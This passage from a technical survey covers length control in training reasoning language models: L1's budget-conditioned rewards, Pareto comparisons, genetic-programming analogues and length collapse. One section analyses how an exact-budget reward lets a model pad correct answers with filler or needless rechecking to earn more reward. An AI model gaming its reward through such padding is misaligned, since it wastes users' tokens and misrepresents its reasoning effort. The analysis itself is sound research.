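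Merging the weights of two models takes less compute than other ways of obtaining further points. The Kimi Team averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, without additional training. NVIDIA's merged Nemotron model, from the DLER work, dominates the original because it scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 and used little more than half the tokens. The shortened model used in the merge was less accurate than the merged model but used even fewer tokens, so it remains on the front. However, merging does not optimise accuracy and length together, and a merged model is not guaranteed to do better than splitting prompts between its two source models.

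### How accuracy changes with length

Nohara and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of these curves. They trained many models under matched conditions, varying only the length control, to find out whether accuracy keeps rising as a trained model writes longer answers.

They used three starting models. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B most extensively, for 480 steps on mathematics and, in separate runs, 360 steps on programming problems. On mathematics, they trained this model with Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths, and with two versions of the loss that have no length penalty. One version averages over each response and the other over all the tokens in a group. For programming, and for the other two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used only ALP and the token-averaged loss.

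They tested the mathematics models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, and the programming models on HumanEval and MBPP+. They sampled 16 or 64 answers per problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer.

In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was most accurate at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks, under all three penalties, and showed the same pattern on both programming benchmarks. The largest reported difference was on AIME 2024, where the best ALP version of Qwen3-4B-Base beat the unpenalised version by about five points with roughly half the tokens.

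Each point on these curves is one trained model, and AIME 2024 is so small that the five-point difference amounts to about one and a half problems. Picking the best of several penalty strengths after seeing the test results also tends to exaggerate a peak. The repetition of the pattern across benchmarks and methods is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

The pattern has exceptions. On Qwen3-1.7B the peak was milder, and omitting the penalty did not lower accuracy. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose almost continuously as length increased, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues note that this is their hardest mathematics benchmark and think that even the models with the longest outputs may not have reached peak accuracy on it. A model that is dominated on AIME 2024 can therefore be on the front for AIME 2025.

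They also used the distilled model to check two simpler explanations. The first is that models with strong penalties might do badly only because they process fewer tokens per step and so learn from less text. When all the models were compared after 576 GPU-hours instead of after the same number of steps, the heavily penalised ones had received more updates but still did worse. The second is that long answers might fail because the test cuts them off. Doubling the limit to 64,000 tokens did not change the pattern, and most responses that had exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one.

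### Better majority answers, more scattered samples

A fall in accuracy could mean that the model's most common answer to a problem is now wrong, or that it is still right but appears less often. To tell these apart, Nohara and colleagues grouped the sampled answers to each problem and found the most common one. They grouped mathematics solutions by final answer and programs by what they returned on a set of test inputs.

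Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give some other answer:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(1-p_q\big)$$

where Q is the set of problems and p is the share of samples that give the most common answer to problem q.

Suppose two models each answer two problems ten times. The short-winded model gets the first problem right eight times and gives one wrong answer twice. On the second problem it is right twice and gives the same wrong answer eight times. The long-winded model is right five times on the first problem and four times on the second, and all its wrong answers differ from one another:

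| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Long answers | 45% | 100% | 55% |

The real results followed this pattern in a less extreme form. Where accuracy on single answers levelled off or fell, mode accuracy kept rising with length, and leakage rose too. On MATH-500, leakage increased steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was high at the shortest and longest lengths and lowest near the most accurate models. Very short answers did not converge on any one result, while very long ones became more spread out around a most common answer that was increasingly often right.

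The team builds on a simple model that Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2025 to explain why making a fixed model think for longer can reduce its accuracy. In that model, answers follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the correct answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and v the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

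$$\frac{1}{\sqrt v}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2v}\right)$$

The reward is highest when v = d², where v is the variance of the model's answers and d is the distance from its typical answer to the correct one. When the typical answer is far from correct, more variation helps up to that point because some answers land closer to the target. When the typical answer is already correct, d is zero and any additional variation lowers the reward. In the experiments, longer training outputs moved the typical answer towards the correct one but also increased the spread. Accuracy on single answers fell once the effect of the wider spread outweighed the improvement in the typical answer.

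A user who sees only one answer should therefore prefer a model near the peak, but someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one may do better with a more verbose model. The set of models on the Pareto front depends on how the answers will be used.

### Comparing methods fairly

Comparing only one model from each method may show little more than a difference in output length. Suppose method A gives one model with 70% accuracy at 2,000 tokens and another with 76% at 4,000, while method B gives a model with 74% at 3,000. None of these models is both shorter and more accurate than another. Splitting prompts evenly between A's two models would average 73% at 3,000 tokens, one point below B at the same length. To make this comparison, researchers need to train models with each method at several strengths.

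A single efficiency score avoids the extra training only by fixing how much accuracy counts relative to length. Under the DRPO paper's score, losing 1% of accuracy cancels a 10% saving in tokens. Someone who values accuracy more could rank the same methods differently. Publishing accuracy and length separately for each benchmark lets readers apply their own weighting.

Every model in a test needs the same limit on response length, and that limit must be high enough for the models to finish. Zeng and colleagues say that their method can outperform strong commercial models under matched reasoning-length budgets. But Kimi's trillion-parameter model averages exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME 2025 and scores 0%, so it almost certainly hit a 2,048-token limit on every problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 2,020 tokens and scores 10.0%. They allowed their own models 8,192 tokens, and the most accurate one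 averaged 3,276. The comparison shows how the larger models perform when cut off early, not how well they reason. The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 7,737 tokens under the 8,192-token limit, so many of its answers were probably cut off too, which makes the trained versions look better.

The comparison should also include a model trained without a length control, and all the models should have the same starting point, training problems and amount of compute. Otherwise the benefit of additional training can be mistaken for a benefit of the penalty. The developer should choose the penalty strength using separate problems, before looking at the test scores.

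A result on one starting model may not hold on another. Nohara and colleagues found that DRPO and averaging the loss over each response both trained the distilled model stably but were unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times the average, compared with 0.45 for the distilled model. Both methods divide by the length of each response, so responses of very different lengths get very unequal weights.

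A comparison of models by their most common answer needs to include the tokens from all the samples. A model that writes 12,000 tokens per answer uses 192,000 for 16 samples. With the same total, a model that writes 6,600 per answer could produce 29. Nohara and colleagues gave every model the same number of samples on a given benchmark, so their mode-accuracy results do not show which model would score highest with an equal number of tokens.

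## Training a model to meet a stated token budget

Most length controls for language models described so far give each model a single balance between accuracy and length. With a budget-conditioned reward, the trainer instead writes a token budget into each prompt and bases part of the reward on how well the response meets it. The model learns to follow the stated budget, so a user can ask the same model for 500 tokens or 3,000.

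### How L1 learns to read a budget

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the two models later used to test LACONIC, to meet a stated token budget. For each of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, they drew a whole number between 100 and 4,000 uniformly at random and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,250 tokens." They then trained with GRPO, comparing rollouts that answered the same problem under the same budget.

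The reward for hitting an exact length is

$$r=c-\alpha\,|n^*-n|$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens and n* is the budget. With α at 0.0003, every 1,000 tokens of error costs 0.3. ShorterBetter's reward has the same form, but its target is the length of the shortest correct rollout, while L1's target comes from the prompt.

This stage lasted 700 steps and produced a model called L1-Exact. Another 120 steps produced L1-Max, which treats the budget as a maximum. Its reward is

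$$r=c\times\text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. Prompts that asked for an exact length still used the first formula during this stage. Under a budget of 2,000 tokens, and with the same α in both formulas, the rewards are:

| Tokens | Exact, correct | Exact, wrong | Maximum, correct | Maximum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
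| 1,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The exact reward penalises a correct answer equally for being 1,000 tokens over or under the budget. A correct answer that misses the budget by more than 3,333 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. Responses in training could not exceed about 4,000 tokens, so this can happen only when the budget is near either end of the range.

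As with a fixed length penalty, standardisation cancels α when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, so only the distance from the budget matters. On problems it can't solve, the model therefore learns to give wrong answers of the requested length rather than short ones.

The maximum-length reward is never lower for a correct answer than for a wrong one, but it varies with length even within the budget. With a 2,000-token budget, a correct answer of exactly 2,000 tokens earns half the full reward. The reward rises to its full value at 1,667 tokens under budget and falls to zero at 1,667 over. Aggarwal and Welleck made the change gradual so that GRPO would still have reward differences to learn from, and they added the 0.5 so that a correct answer slightly over budget would earn more than a wrong one.

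As a result, training can discourage a correct answer that stays within the budget. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, and a group has seven correct answers of 1,000 tokens and an eighth of 2,000. The seven receive a reward of 0.80 each and the eighth receives 0.50. The group averages 0.76, so the eighth gets a negative advantage. The pressure to shorten answers is weaker under large budgets. With a budget of 4,000, every correct answer of up to 2,333 tokens receives the full reward, so shortening it further doesn't increase the reward.

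### How closely responses matched the request

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. They report two measures of error. The mean error compares the average length over a whole dataset with the request, so long and short responses offset each other. The root-mean-square error measures how far individual responses typically miss. They also trained the model for another 500 steps to see whether its precision would improve:

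| Tasks | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| GPQA and LSAT | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| MMLU | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The 3% figure for mathematics makes the control look tighter than it is for a single user. Responses of 1,600 and 2,400 tokens to a request for 2,000 have a mean error of zero, although each misses by 20%. If the errors on mathematics followed a bell curve centred on the requested length, about one response in seven would run more than 20% over. An operator with a strict limit would still need to set a hard cap or request fewer tokens than the limit.

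On MMLU, the mean error is almost as large as the root-mean-square error, so most responses must miss the token budget in the same direction. The errors are largest at high budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is of little use for these factual questions, an explanation that would fit if the model tended to stop early.

Longer training nearly halved the typical deviation from the token budget on mathematics. It also improved length control on the other tasks, none of which appeared in training. However, it seems to have slightly lowered accuracy at high token counts. Aggarwal and Welleck think this is because a model that follows its budget more strictly is less free to exceed it on a hard problem.

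### Accuracy at different budgets

On the mathematics benchmarks, each doubling of response length raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The same pattern held on GPQA and LSAT but was weaker on MMLU.

Aggarwal and Welleck compare L1 with two versions of its starting model. One is the original, whose developers had trained it with a limit of 24,000 tokens. The other had further training with a limit of 4,000 tokens but no stated budgets, which makes it the fairer baseline. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Exact scored about 1% below this baseline and L1-Max matched it. The results on AIME are less favourable:

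| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| 4,000-token limit, no stated budget | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

L1-Max scores 3.9 to 4.8 points below the fairer baseline and 5.8 to 12.9 below the original. Much of the gap to the original comes from the 4,000-token training limit, which the team imposed to save compute, but the rest appears to result from learning to follow budgets. A budget of 1,024 tokens then roughly halves L1's remaining accuracy on these problems.

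Budget forcing, an earlier method, controls length without training by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or inserting the word "Wait" to make the model continue. L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, partly because it fits its response to the budget, while budget forcing often stops the reasoning midway.

L1 also compares well with ordinary models that write short answers. Aggarwal and Welleck matched response lengths as closely as they could and averaged accuracy over AIME 2025, MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench:

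| Comparison model | Its result | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 41.0%, 752 tokens | 41.2%, 758 tokens | 46.2%, 720 tokens |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 41.2%, 824 tokens | 41.9%, 820 tokens | 48.5%, 866 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 45.6%, 840 tokens | 42.2%, 859 tokens | 47.8%, 816 tokens |

L1-Max beat all three, including two far larger models. But L1 had specialised in competition mathematics and the two larger models had not, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. GPT-4o also scored higher on OlympiadBench (42.4% to 40.5%).

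A user with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long response or on a vote among several short ones. Aggarwal and Welleck compared the two with the same total number of tokens, and voting was almost always worse. They ran the voting test only once, so small differences in its results may be due to chance.

### Budgets in a released model

Commercial services often let users set a model's "effort" or "thinking budget". These names do not show how the settings work. The developer may have trained the model to follow an instruction, or the software may stop the reasoning at a limit.

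The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a training stage that uses both of L1's rewards after ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The team appended an instruction to think for a maximum of N tokens and drew N from five values: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. It trained for about 300 steps with the exact reward to teach the model to control its length, then for about 100 steps with the maximum reward to shorten responses where possible.

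The team chose a small set of budgets to speed up learning. Each value appears in about a fifth of the prompts, whereas L1's training spread its prompts over 3,901 possible values. Because of how the five values are spaced, only one budget in five is above about 8,200 tokens, whereas half would have been if the team had drawn budgets evenly between 100 and 16,384. The drawback is that when a user asks for 3,000 tokens, the model has to generalise between two budgets it was trained on.

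A wider range of budgets also needs a smaller α. With L1's α, a correct 4,000-token answer under an exact budget of 16,384 tokens would earn −2.7, far less than a wrong answer of the requested length.

In their 2026 comparison of efficient reasoning methods, Zeng and colleagues report that L1 averaged 43.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 4,573 tokens per response, while DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 59.6% with 4,741. L1's average length is above every budget in Aggarwal and Welleck's training, so the result is not a good test of how L1 performs within the range it was trained on. Zeng and colleagues' own method, TokenProbe, uses a length limit that the trainer sets, so the user cannot choose a budget.

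### What the user gains and still has to decide

With a fixed penalty per token, the developer has to train the model to find out how long its responses will be. Even LACONIC needed a separate training run for each of its four budgets, whereas L1 covers the range with one model. L1's user chooses among the trade-offs after training, much as a GP user can choose from a Pareto front, and can request an intermediate length that no linear penalty would select. The trainer still has to set α, but α determines how strictly the model follows the budget rather than how short its responses are.

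A sensible budget is hard to choose because it depends on the difficulty of the problem, which the user often doesn't know before the model has tried it. A budget of 1,024 tokens may be generous for arithmetic and far too small for AIME. Applying one budget to every prompt has the same weakness as a single length cap.

An exact budget can also reward the model for padding its answers. Suppose the budget is 3,600 tokens and a problem needs only 400. A correct 400-token answer gets a reward of 0.04, barely more than a wrong answer of 3,600 tokens. Adding 3,200 tokens of filler to the correct answer raises its reward to 1. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact may use extra tokens on simple problems. L1-Max largely avoids this, and it often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens.

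Some of the extra length is probably useful, since accuracy rises with the budget. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common, relative to length, in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. In one example, L1-Exact had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a budget of 512 tokens it got 391,600, which led to a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens it got the right sum, 291,600, and solved the problem.

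Checking can also be filler. Chang and colleagues measured how much of a reasoning trace comes after the model first states its final answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this was 39.8% of the trace when the answer was correct and 42.5% when it was wrong. On MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of traces, so later checking rarely changed the answer. They did not study models trained to meet a budget, but their results show that such a model could easily reach a long budget by rechecking an answer it has already settled on. Counting words can't distinguish this from checking that catches a mistake.

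### Operator equalisation

The nearest GP method steers the sizes of a whole population towards a chosen distribution. Dignum and Poli, in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP* (2008), divide program sizes into bins and have the user say what share of the population each bin should hold. The system then fills each new generation as follows:

1. Create a child by ordinary crossover and measure its size.
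2. Accept it with the probability currently attached to its bin. Otherwise discard it and create another.
3. At the end of the generation, raise the probability for bins with too few programs and lower it for bins with too many.

The adjustment in the last step is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}+0.1\times\frac{\text{target}-\text{actual}}{\text{target}}$$

If a bin should hold 200 programs but holds 300, its acceptance probability falls by 0.05. Like LACONIC's multiplier, the probability keeps changing as long as the error lasts.

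Dignum and Poli tested the method with populations of 10,000 programs, 100 generations, and a limit of 100 nodes. The distribution of program sizes started far from uniform and became uniform within about 20 generations. Some bins for small programs stayed slightly underfilled because crossover rarely produced programs of those sizes, and the filter only accepts or rejects the programs crossover creates.

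The effect on quality depended on the problem. On ten-bit parity, runs with targets that favoured large programs found better solutions than runs with the 100-node limit alone, while runs with a target that favoured small programs did worst. On symbolic regression with ten variables, every target gave worse results than the limit alone. Small programs are relatively good at this task early on, so runs benefit from exploring them for 10 or 15 generations before moving to larger ones, but a fixed target prevents that shift. Controlling sizes precisely does not help if the user asks for the wrong sizes. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012) also point out in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* that the user has to specify the distribution.

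### A target that follows fitness

*Reassembling Operator Equalisation* (Silva, 2011) describes a later version that sets the target itself. The system gives each bin a capacity proportional to the average fitness of its programs, and recalculates the capacities every generation. If three bins have average fitnesses of 10, 20 and 30, their capacities in a population of 600 are 100, 200 and 300.

A child enters the population if its bin has room. If the bin is full, the child enters only if it is the best program in that bin. If the child is too large for any existing bin, the system opens a new bin for it only if it is the best program of the run so far.

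Silva tested this version on the hard practical problem of predicting how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, using 241 measurements of each of 260 molecules. Average program size levelled off, and the method reached a given fitness with much smaller programs than standard genetic programming needed.

She expected the method to work by excluding tiny, useless programs and needlessly large ones. To test this, she combined two older techniques that should do the same. One makes several children per pair of parents and keeps the best. The other rejects trees above a moving depth limit unless they are the best so far. None of the combinations controlled size nearly as well as the method.

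The actual targets gave every bin about the same capacity, including those for very small programs, even though capacity was meant to follow fitness. Silva traces this to a few extremely bad programs in almost every generation. Suppose three bins have average errors of 20, 30 and 40, and a fourth has 10,000. If the system converts errors to fitness by subtracting them from 10,000, the first three bins score 9,980, 9,970 and 9,960 and get almost identical capacities.

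When Silva deliberately made the target flat, programs fitted the training data significantly better than with any of the other methods, at about the same average size. The test results did not differ significantly. She concludes that the method avoids bloat because it keeps searching among short programs even after better, longer ones appear. The evidence comes from one dataset, but it counts against her original explanation.

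L1's training is similar in that it draws short budgets as often as long ones throughout. This may be one reason L1 is accurate at short lengths, but Aggarwal and Welleck did not try any other distribution of budgets.

Operator equalisation controls program size by discarding programs, which wastes computation. The original version rejects a child on size alone, so it wastes only the work of creating it. The self-adjusting version has to run a child whenever its bin is full or missing, because acceptance then depends on fitness. Silva acknowledges that the method is inefficient. She compares methods by generation, and a generation with many rejections involves far more computation, so part of the better fit with a flat target may come from more search.

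### Why a GP program has no instruction to follow

L1 can meet different budgets with one set of weights because it generates a new response to every prompt, and the prompt can change the response's length. A GP program is itself the output of the search, so its size is already fixed when it runs. Its inputs are the task's variables, such as x in the x² + x example. Adding a desired size to those inputs could change the program's result, but not its number of nodes.

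In genetic programming, the user requests a size from the search system, which enforces it by rejecting programs. A user who wants 30 nodes can take the best program from the 30-node bin, so the size is easy to guarantee. A language model learns to control its length and does so only approximately, but the user can change the request with every question.

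## When outputs shrink too early

A length control can shorten outputs before the search has found any good ones. The control rewards shorter outputs immediately, whereas better outputs may take many generations or training steps to appear. The result may be length collapse, in which outputs become very short and their quality falls.

### How a search settles on short answers

Suppose a model can respond to a hard question in two ways. It can guess in 100 tokens and be right 10% of the time, or it can reason for 2,000 tokens. At the start of training its reasoning succeeds 15% of the time, but with practice it would succeed 60% of the time. Its average rewards, with and without a price of 0.0001 per token, are:

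| Price per token | Guessing | Reasoning, before practice | Reasoning, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

The penalty makes guessing earn more reward than reasoning until reasoning succeeds 29% of the time. Training therefore moves the model away from reasoning, even though reasoning would eventually have earned four times as much. Without the penalty, reasoning earns more from the start, so the model gets the practice it needs.

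As the model guesses more often, it produces fewer examples of reasoning that beats guessing. If it reasons in only 1% of its rollouts, 92% of groups of eight contain no reasoning at all, and about one group in 84 contains a correct reasoned answer. GRPO still gives a lone success among seven wrong guesses a large advantage, +2.65, so the model could return to reasoning, but it gets very few chances to do so.

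A GP population can get stuck in the same way. Tiny programs exist from the first generation, while a larger program whose fitness gain outweighs the penalty for its extra nodes may take several lucky crossovers to produce. Once tiny programs fill the population, crossover has little material for building larger ones, as with the single-node populations that can form under Pareto selection.

### Populations that fail and populations that succeed

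Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996) found in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* that penalising longer programs limited program size. In many cases, however, this parsimony pressure also made the results worse. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998), Soule and Foster traced the poor averages to "failed" populations, whose results outweighed those of the populations in which the pressure had worked.

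Average error can hide the benefits of parsimony pressure. In an invented example, ten runs without pressure all end with an error of 3. With pressure, seven runs end with an error of 1 and three fail with an error of 14. The average rises to 4.9, so pressure appears harmful, even though it improved seven of the ten runs. A user who can do three runs and keep the best would be better off with pressure, since all three would fail only 2.7% of the time.

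Soule and Foster also measured the effect of parsimony pressure through the relationship between program size and performance within a population, and found that this measure could serve as a partial indicator of the population's success or failure.

In the earlier population of five programs, with 10 to 50 nodes, each additional node went with about 0.07 more fitness. A penalty of 0.1 per node exceeds that gain, so under fitness-proportional selection the average program would shrink by about 0.64 nodes in the next generation. The relationship between size and fitness therefore helps predict whether a penalty will shrink programs, but it describes only the programs that already exist. If no 100-node program has appeared, the relationship can't show that one would solve the problem. Once every program has a single node, size no longer varies and the relationship can't be measured.

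### Two penalties and a cap

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly clear collapse in a language model. Its method, BCR, puts three problems in one prompt and caps the total length of the response. If the model writes too much about the first problem, it may run out of tokens before it answers the third. Training therefore favors short answers even though the reward has no term for length.

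They trained JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, whose developers had already trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, rewarding only accuracy. The trainer sampled four responses to each prompt. Each response had to answer three problems within 5,120 tokens, or about 1,707 per problem, roughly a third of what the model normally used. The reward was twice the fraction of correct answers, plus 1 if all three answers were in the required format.

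For comparison, the team added a length term to this reward:

$$r=w\,a+f-\frac{n}{n_{\max}}$$

where a is the fraction of correct answers, f is 1 for correct format and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens and n_max the maximum. They tried accuracy weights, w, of 2 and 5. Both runs collapsed. The length reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to zero, and the outputs became truncated and degenerate. With the cap alone, rewards rose steadily throughout training.

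The evidence for the collapse is a plot of training curves. According to its caption, accuracy rewards become negative. The paper's formula does not allow negative accuracy rewards, so the plot may show something other than plain accuracy.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a conflict between the length penalty and the accuracy reward, because the penalty charges even for tokens that a correct solution needs. The numbers suggest a more specific problem. If n_max is the same 5,120 tokens as the cap, three properly formatted responses earn:

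| Response | Cap only | Penalty, w = 2 | Penalty, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, two answers correct | 2.33 | 1.55 | 3.55 |
| 4,000 tokens, none correct | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 150 tokens, none correct | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A response with two correct answers always scores higher than a quick guess. But with the penalty, a failed attempt of 4,000 tokens scores 0.75 lower than a failed guess, while with the cap alone the two score the same. Reasoning at that length therefore scores higher on average than guessing only if the model solves more than 38% of the problems when w is 2, or 15% when w is 5.

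The starting model may well have been below these thresholds. Given three problems at once, it solved 20.0% of AIME 2025 and 24.6% of Minerva. It used around 4,000 tokens per problem, more than twice what the training cap allowed, so correct answers were probably even rarer at the start of training. A higher accuracy weight also has no effect in groups where all four responses have the same accuracy.

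### Whether constraints beat penalties

Yang and colleagues tested one form of penalty at one length weight, and the penalised runs appear to have kept the cap. If so, the experiment shows that adding this penalty to a capped run ruined it. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that hard constraints are fundamentally better than soft penalties.

A cap also penalizes long responses, because one that runs out of tokens before the third answer loses that answer's share of the accuracy reward and the whole format reward, which together can total 1.67 out of a possible 3. The developer also has to choose the cap carefully. When the team lowered it from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, including from 33.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2025 and from 87.5% to 82.5% on AMC.

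The default cap did not preserve accuracy on every benchmark either. On single problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens than before. Its accuracy rose on three benchmarks but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems, and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500. A 4-billion-parameter model with a looser cap of 8,000 tokens improved on all five benchmarks while using 16% to 32% fewer tokens.

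Other experiments show that penalties don't always cause a collapse. In the 1,000-step runs of Weng and colleagues, GR³ and GRLC lost quality gradually as compression increased, and the penalised models of Nohara and colleagues covered a range of lengths and accuracies. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) links a penalty to longer reasoning. Without a length penalty, the model's answers lengthened rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than in the unpenalised run.

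Many of the successful penalties differ from the one that failed in the BCR experiment in how they treat wrong answers. Arora and Zanette penalize length only in correct answers. LACONIC applies no penalty below its length budget, and when its developers removed that exemption, their run collapsed early in training. A reward that keeps rising as a wrong answer gets shorter is riskier, because the model can earn more reward on problems it can't yet solve just by shortening its answers.

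### More collapses, with and without penalties

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tests this risk. It trains models using GRPO, with a brevity bonus for correct answers at a fixed weight of 0.3 and a length penalty for wrong answers at a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The paper counts a run as collapsed if mean reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps.

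Every run that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Larger weights generally shortened responses sooner, but the runs did not collapse in order of weight. The paper concludes that the presence of a length gradient matters, not its size. GRPO's standardisation would explain much of this, since it cancels the weight whenever every answer in a group is wrong.

Another run with no penalty on wrong answers (a weight of zero), started from a different initialisation, still collapsed midway through training. That run kept the brevity bonus, which standardisation can amplify in groups where every answer is correct. The result also resembles Soule and Foster's, in which some populations failed and others succeeded. When the same setting can either work or fail, one training run is weak evidence of how often it fails.

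Reasoning can disappear even without an explicit length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tracks response length under three rewards for questions about audio. With plain GRPO, length held steady briefly, then fell to nearly zero, leaving terse answers with no reasoning trace. A reward that also graded the reasoning steps, but did not penalise length, led to unbounded growth. Grading the steps and penalising length together kept length stable. The length penalty was part of the remedy here because the reward for reasoning steps encouraged the model to keep reasoning.

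*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a similar "reasoning collapse" on tasks such as judging the quality of a response. Once the model learned that guessing the label earned as much reward as reasoning, or more, its reasoning shrank towards zero length. The paper proposes a length penalty that works in the opposite direction, forcing the model to reason at length without lowering the quality of its final judgement.

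Short answers are not necessarily a failure on such tasks. The same paper finds that prompting commercial models to reason explicitly lowered their performance on most of the subjective tasks. If guessing is more accurate, a model that stops reasoning has learned something useful. Shortening becomes a collapse when the model loses reasoning that would have improved with practice or that it needs for other questions.

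### Starting the penalty late

The simplest remedy is to find good outputs first and shorten them afterwards. Kalganova and Miller (1999), in *Evolving more efficient digital circuits by allowing circuit layout evolution*, did this with logic circuits. At first they scored each circuit only by the percentage of its output bits that were correct. Once the search had found fully correct circuits, the score also depended on how many gates they used, so an incorrect circuit could never score higher for being small.

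A logic circuit is finished when every output bit is correct, which the system can check. A language model working on an open-ended supply of problems has no such finishing point, so the developer has to decide when its reasoning is good enough to start shortening. The Kimi Team starts the penalty late to avoid slowing early progress, then keeps it constant for the rest of the run. A late start would work in the guessing example because, after practice, reasoning earns 0.40 even with the penalty, compared with 0.09 for guessing.

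Starting the penalty late protects only what the model has already learned. In that example, the reward still favours guessing on any problem where reasoning succeeds less than 29% of the time, however late the penalty begins. In the BCR experiment, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B had completed a whole course of reinforcement learning without a length penalty, but it still collapsed when the team combined a penalty with three problems per prompt. Whether a late start works depends on how often the model succeeds under the conditions in which the penalty starts, not on how many steps it has trained for.

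A lazy length penalty addresses this by taking effect once accuracy is high enough, rather than at a fixed training step. The trainer can apply the rule to each prompt, penalizing length only in groups where most answers are correct. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a smoother version that penalizes length only in correct answers and adjusts the penalty to the question's difficulty, so that it is strongest on simple questions.

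The same reward gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length and 0 to an ordinary wrong answer. A model that is unlikely to finish in time therefore gets a higher reward by submitting any wrong answer early. This penalty may help prevent endless responses, but it brings back some of the incentive to give up on hard problems that the rest of the formula avoids.

### Switching the penalty off and on

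A trainer can also switch off the penalty when accuracy falls, for instance by applying it only while accuracy is within five points of its best value so far. This takes effect immediately, whereas the adaptive penalty weight based on a reference model's accuracy decreases gradually and may still penalize length well after the damage begins.

Noise in the accuracy measurements makes this rule harder to use. If a model's true accuracy is steady at 60% and the trainer measures it on 128 answers per step, the best of 100 readings will typically be about 11 points too high. The switch would then keep the penalty off in roughly nine steps out of ten, even though accuracy had not fallen. Averaging over several steps avoids most of these false alarms but brings back a delay.

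Training can alternate between constrained and free phases without having to detect a fall in output length. A free phase lets the model find longer solutions, and the next constrained phase removes the parts it doesn't need. LACONIC can produce a similar pattern automatically when its multiplier returns to zero. ThinkPrune, by contrast, only tightens its cap from one round to the next.

Yang and colleagues object to training schedules with planned stages because each stage needs its own tuning. They describe DeepScaleR and FastCuRL as having three to five stages that progressively lengthen or shorten the reasoning, and ProRL as having eight, with a redesigned length control at each one. In their comparison, BroRL-1.5B, which extends ProRL, scored 36.9% on AIME 2025 with 5,435 tokens and 92.1% on MATH-500 with 2,996. The 1.5-billion-parameter BCR model scored 33.3% and 87.6%, with about 40%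 fewer tokens on each.

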